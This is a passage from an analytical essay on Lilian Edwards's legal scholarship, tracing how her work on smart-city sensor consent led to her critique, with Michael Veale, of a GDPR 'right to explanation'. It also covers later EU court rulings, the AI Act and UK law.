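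Other researchers went further and let software decide for the user. Morel and Fischer-Hübner (2023), in *Automating privacy decisions*, report that such software can predict people's choices with more than 95% accuracy. At 95%, someone who passed 40 sensors a day would still get about two wrong decisions daily. When Colnago and colleagues interviewed people about assistants for the Internet of Things, participants also disliked fully automatic decisions because they wanted to stay in control.

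### Whether consent in advance is still consent

Sticky consent seems to have the same faults as the consent Edwards criticised. A woman who allowed "traffic counting" last year knew nothing about the company that installed a sensor this morning, so her agreement is neither specific to that company nor informed. Morel and Fischer-Hübner conclude that fully automatic consent conflicts with the GDPR, which requires a clear affirmative act. Sticky consent also seems to repeat the notice-and-choice model, except that software reads the notice and makes the choice. It can't ensure that consent is freely given, because a passenger whose phone is set to refuse consent may still have to stop using the bus.

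Colnago and colleagues suggested holding the data back for a while after an automatic acceptance, so that the person could review the decision and object. Morel and Fischer-Hübner reply that this would still not be valid consent in Europe, because it would treat the person's silence as agreement.

Automatic refusal is much easier to defend than automatic consent. People don't have to be informed to refuse, and Article 21(5) of the GDPR expressly lets them use automated means to object to processing. An assistant could find the sensors whose operators never ask for consent, identify those operators and object on its user's behalf.

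The assistant could then ask its user about the few requests it shouldn't decide alone, such as those for sensitive data. It would explain each request when it arose, and she would give any consent herself. This is probably the best reply to the objection, and it makes Edwards's idea more useful for refusing requests in advance than for consenting to them.

Refusing to be tracked can require people to identify themselves. Smart Places, an American opt-out service for phone tracking in shops and other venues, asked people to enter their phone's identifying number so that companies would know which phone to ignore. The opt-out would stop working once that number changed. Cameras have a similar problem, because software must identify a person before it can exclude her.

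Operators must also cooperate. Morel and Fischer-Hübner note that earlier systems for matching people's preferences with websites' policies never caught on, partly because websites had to publish those policies in a machine-readable form. "Do Not Track", a browser setting that asked websites not to follow the user, also failed to spread, because no law required websites to obey it.

The European Commission tried to introduce such a law in the Digital Omnibus. Its proposed Article 88b of the GDPR would have let a browser or device automatically signal people's choices about tracking, according to CADE's *noyb says EU Council move could keep cookie banners*. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that the member states removed the article on 18 June 2026, and Cornelißen confirms that their October position does not require browsers to send such signals.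 The 19 groups want the signals to be binding for each controller and each purpose, which would bring them closer to the specific consent that the GDPR requires.

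## From sensor data to profiling: Edwards's later work on algorithms

Edwards wrote on CREATe's research blog that smart cities had to some extent "kick started my interest in algorithmic transparency and regulation". The best-known result is *Slave to the Algorithm*, a 2017 article in the Duke Law & Technology Review that she wrote with Michael Veale, then a doctoral candidate at University College London. They argued that a right to have automated decisions explained was probably not the remedy people needed.

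Edwards also links the two subjects directly in her blog post, writing that where people cannot give informed consent to sharing their data, the result may be "profiling harms further down the line". Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as health, reliability or movements. She does not explain in the post how a card reader on a bus leads to such a prediction, but her other work covers most of the steps.

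### From a bus journey to a profile

The reuse of data links Edwards's work on smart cities to her later work on algorithms. The abstract of *Privacy, Security and Data Protection in Smart Cities* lists the repurposing of big data from the Internet of Things among its key issues, because purpose limitation is supposed to restrict it. Edwards and Veale later described machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from past data, as "fundamentally based around the idea of repurposing data".

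Edwards's example of reuse was police requests for Oyster card records. Her figures are mostly accurate, although they do not all measure the same thing. According to Statewatch's *UK*, police asked for journey information seven times in 2004 and 61 times in January 2006 alone. Statewatch gives the same early total as Edwards, 243 requests, but says 223 succeeded, while Edwards says 229. Her figure is probably right, because it matches the success rate of about 94% that SecurityInfoWatch reported.

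The later total of 22,000 is harder to compare with these because it includes "other personal information" as well as Oyster data, according to the Guardian's *Metropolitan police requests TfL's data 22,000 times over four years*. The yearly numbers are also fairly steady, at 5,295 in 2008 and 6,258 in 2011, so much of the apparent sharp rise since 2006 may come from a change in what people were counting. The official figures for 2010 also conflict. The Guardian gives 5,046 requests, but BBC News' *Met Police request for Oyster data scrutiny 'rises'* gives 6,576, of which the transport authority refused 810.

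Demand did keep growing. In a board report, the transport authority TfL counted 11,742 requests in 2015 from the police and other law enforcement bodies, excluding requests for London Underground's CCTV. TfL attributed the rise partly to "increasing awareness of the benefits of TfL data as an investigative tool" and credited the data with helping to reduce crime on the network. British law allowed such disclosures for detecting crime, so the requests did not necessarily breach purpose limitation.

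Once sensor data has been collected, it can be used to infer how people live. Edwards and Veale give the example of the home energy meter. Appliances use power in recognisable ways. A kettle takes two or three kilowatts for a few minutes, while a fridge takes far less and switches on and off all day. With a reading every few seconds, software can often pick out the separate appliances. Half-hourly readings are less detailed but can still suggest when a household gets up and when it is away. Someone who boils a kettle at four every morning might work shifts, be ill or have a new baby. The software may guess wrongly, and the household can't correct the mistake if it doesn't know about the guess.

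Removing names from such data gives limited protection. Edwards and Veale cite *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), in which Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people. Four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

Inference also blurs the law's distinction between ordinary and sensitive data. EU law protects information about health, religion or sexuality more strictly than other personal data. Edwards and Veale left open whether this stricter protection covers step counts from a fitness tracker when an insurer uses them to judge someone's health. The EU's Court of Justice has since leaned towards applying it. In a Lithuanian case in August 2022, the court held that a partner's name in an official's declaration of interests was sensitive data, because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

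Finally, somebody applies the inference to a person. Suppose an insurer studies the meter readings of 10,000 volunteers and finds that households with a certain night-time pattern make more claims. It can then charge a new customer more because her readings show the same pattern. Refusing to take part in the study would not have helped her, since the pattern came from other people's data. Edwards and Veale argue that a profile describes someone by contrast with everyone else in the dataset, so it belongs to a group as much as to that person. Data protection law gives rights to individuals but does much less to regulate who controls the pattern.

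### Where the 2017 article uses the earlier one

*Slave to the Algorithm* cites Edwards's smart cities article twice. In the first citation, Edwards and Veale say that people's everyday activities, especially in smart environments, leave "trails of potentially sensitive latent personal data" with controllers who may be difficult to identify. The data are "latent" in that a meter reading, for example, reveals little until somebody analyses it.

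The second citation supports the phrase "notice and choice fallacy", the mistaken belief that notice and choice give people control over their data. It is the more important of the two citations because the rest of the 2017 argument is modelled on it.

A third connection has to be inferred. In her Nijmegen lecture, Edwards listed "greater algorithmic transparency" among the solutions for smart cities, including the GDPR's extended right to information about automated processing. A year later, she and Veale doubted that right. They do not describe this as a change of mind, and one line on a slide is weak evidence of what she believed in 2016. Still, the second article seems to scrutinize a remedy the first had recommended.

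### The transparency fallacy

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR contained a "right to an explanation" of algorithmic decisions, and the press took up the idea enthusiastically. Sandra Wachter and colleagues replied that no such right existed. Edwards and Veale thought that the GDPR might contain something like it but that people expected far too much of it.

Edwards and Michael Veale used the term *transparency fallacy* for the illusion that a right to an explanation is by itself a remedy. They had seen online consent become a formality that legitimised whatever a company was going to do anyway, and they feared "meaningless transparency" to match "meaningless consent".

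Edwards and Veale first argue that individuals would struggle to use the right. Someone must suspect that a system has treated them badly, ask for an explanation, understand it and then mount a challenge, and most people have neither the time nor the expertise. Those who do ask may also get the worst explanations. Their cases are likely to be unusual, since the system's result struck them as odd, and many methods of explaining a complex model build a simpler one that leaves unusual cases out. This worry is plausible, but Edwards and Veale admit that they had no empirical research to support it.

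They also found the law narrow and confusing. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Many important systems only advise a human, so the article may not cover them. It was also unclear whether a model's output, often just a probability, counts as a "decision". Where the law does permit automated decisions, for example with explicit consent, people can demand a human review and contest the result. An explanation is mentioned only in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but does not normally create rights.

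Article 15 looked more promising because it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. But Wachter and colleagues read this as a general description of the system, which would not tell an applicant why she was turned down. The preamble also protects trade secrets. Edwards and Veale, however, thought Article 15 could cover a particular decision, and perhaps one in which a human had played some part.

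The third difficulty concerns groups. Edwards and Veale illustrate it with a study by Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard. In 2013 Sweeney searched for 2,184 names associated with different racial groups and recorded the advertisements that Google delivered. On one of the two websites she tested, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. A person with such a name probably could not have used Article 22, because a single advertisement that she could ignore would not significantly affect her. To use the extra protection for sensitive data, she would have to show that the system relied on race, which she could not find out without the explanation she was asking for. Even a perfect explanation of her own case would not reveal the bias, which Sweeney could see only by comparing thousands of results.

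Edwards and Veale add that many people don't want an explanation. Mario Costeja González, who won the "right to be forgotten" case against Google in 2014, wanted the search engine to stop showing an old notice about debts he had repaid. He had no apparent interest in how it ranked its results.

The argument about groups seems the strongest of these, because it would hold even if every individual received a clear explanation and had time to read it. The argument about the GDPR's wording was always the most open to challenge, since a court could interpret that wording differently.

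### A right to better decisions

Edwards and Veale wanted organisations to build better systems in the first place, and outside bodies to examine each system as a whole. The GDPR already had some tools for this, including compulsory impact assessments and a duty to design for data protection from the start. It also encourages certification, in which an independent body might approve the software, its results or the people using it. But they warned that regulators lacked money and technical staff, that privacy seals had a poor record, and that these measures could end in a lot of form-filling.

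Edwards and Veale (2018) changed their position on explanations slightly in their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm*. They accepted that meaningful information about an algorithm was more technically possible than people commonly thought, but believed this made the fallacy worse, presumably because a right that looks workable is more likely to persuade legislators that they need do nothing more.

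They also found a better model for the right itself. A French law of 2016 and a decree of March 2017 require public authorities to explain administrative decisions that involve an algorithm. On request, the authority must give:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- the data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to that person;
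- the operations it carried out.

The French law also covers decisions that are only partly automated. If a council used software to rank applicants for housing and an official approved the list, an applicant could ask what counted against her. But the law doesn't apply to private companies that score their own customers.

In the 2018 article, Edwards and Veale also discuss who should bring a challenge. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise an organisation to act for them, and lets member states allow organisations to act without anyone's authority. The second power suits smart cities better because it does not depend on a resident noticing that something is wrong, but the British government was unwilling to use it. Such organisations would also need access to the systems, and Edwards and Veale knew of no reported British case in which a court had ordered disclosure of a decision system's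 source code. In a 1993 land dispute, a tribunal that could not tell how software had reached a figure disregarded it instead of investigating. Edwards and Veale proposed that outsiders be able to examine public bodies' models and data in secure depositories, like those in which statisticians study confidential records.

### The case for explanations

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles defended the right in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that Article 15 and its companion provisions amount to a right to an explanation, and that information is "meaningful" if it helps a person use her other rights, which a formula she can't follow does not do. They also doubted that general and specific explanations differ so much. Most of these systems always give the same output for the same input, so a good enough account of the system, together with a person's own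 data, should explain her result.

Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell offered a practical method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, also from 2017. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if she earned £45,000. She needs no expertise to understand this. She can correct the salary if it is wrong, and if it is right she knows what would have to change. The bank need not reveal how its model works. The method also partly addresses the concern about unusual applicants, because the explanation comes from the real model rather than a simplified copy.

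These proposals weaken the claim that people lack the expertise to use an explanation. They do little for people who lack the time to use one, and even less to expose harm to groups. A bus passenger could learn from a counterfactual why fraud software had flagged her card, but many passengers would have to compare their answers before anyone noticed that the software was flagging one district more than the rest. Edwards and Veale are also less hostile to such methods than their paper's title suggests. They liked tools that let people change their details and see how their credit score changes, and they thought that explanations built from outside a model could avoid the problem of trade secrets. The main disagreement is over how much these methods can achieve.

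### What the courts and the AI Act have settled

The EU's Court of Justice has since resolved several of the legal doubts, mostly in favour of the people affected. Its judgment of 7 December 2023 concerned SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, which had scored a person who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA said it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, although it understood it, and the lender would owe an explanation without having the information to give one.

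The ruling answers Edwards and Veale's question about what counts as a decision, at least for scores of this kind, and partly answers their question about human involvement. By the same reasoning, a firm that turned travel or energy data into risk scores for insurers could not avoid responsibility by saying that the insurers make the decisions. It remains unsettled how heavily a person must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. The ruling may well not cover a judge who treats a score as one factor among ten.

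*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15 entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but not to send her a complex formula. The first kind of explanation is close to what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had suggested. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

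That settles the dispute about general and specific explanations, largely in favour of Selbst and Powles, and it stops companies from refusing an explanation simply by citing trade secrecy. But Edwards and Veale could fairly point out that it took the Austrian authorities, the national courts and the EU's highest court to explain a refusal over €10 a month. The customer at least knew that she had been refused, whereas a resident who never sees a cheaper tariff because of her profile has no refusal to ask about.

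Article 86 of the AI Act addresses one remaining gap. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or rights. The decision need not be fully automated. The right covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and access to public benefits, but, like the Act's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, it excludes traffic and utilities. It seems to have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems, so in December 2026 it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it.

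EU law has responded to group harms by letting organisations sue on behalf of consumers. In April 2022 the Court of Justice allowed a German consumer association to sue Meta over data protection without a mandate from any user. Since June 2023, EU countries have also had to let approved organisations bring collective actions for consumers, including under the GDPR. Such actions are much closer to what Edwards and Veale wanted than any explanation is, but an organisation still has to find out that a harmful profile exists before it can sue.

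These rulings do not bind UK courts, because they came after the UK had left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with looser rules. Organisations may now make significant decisions about people entirely by machine on most lawful grounds, as long as they tell those people and let them contest the result with a human reviewer. The limits are tighter for sensitive data.
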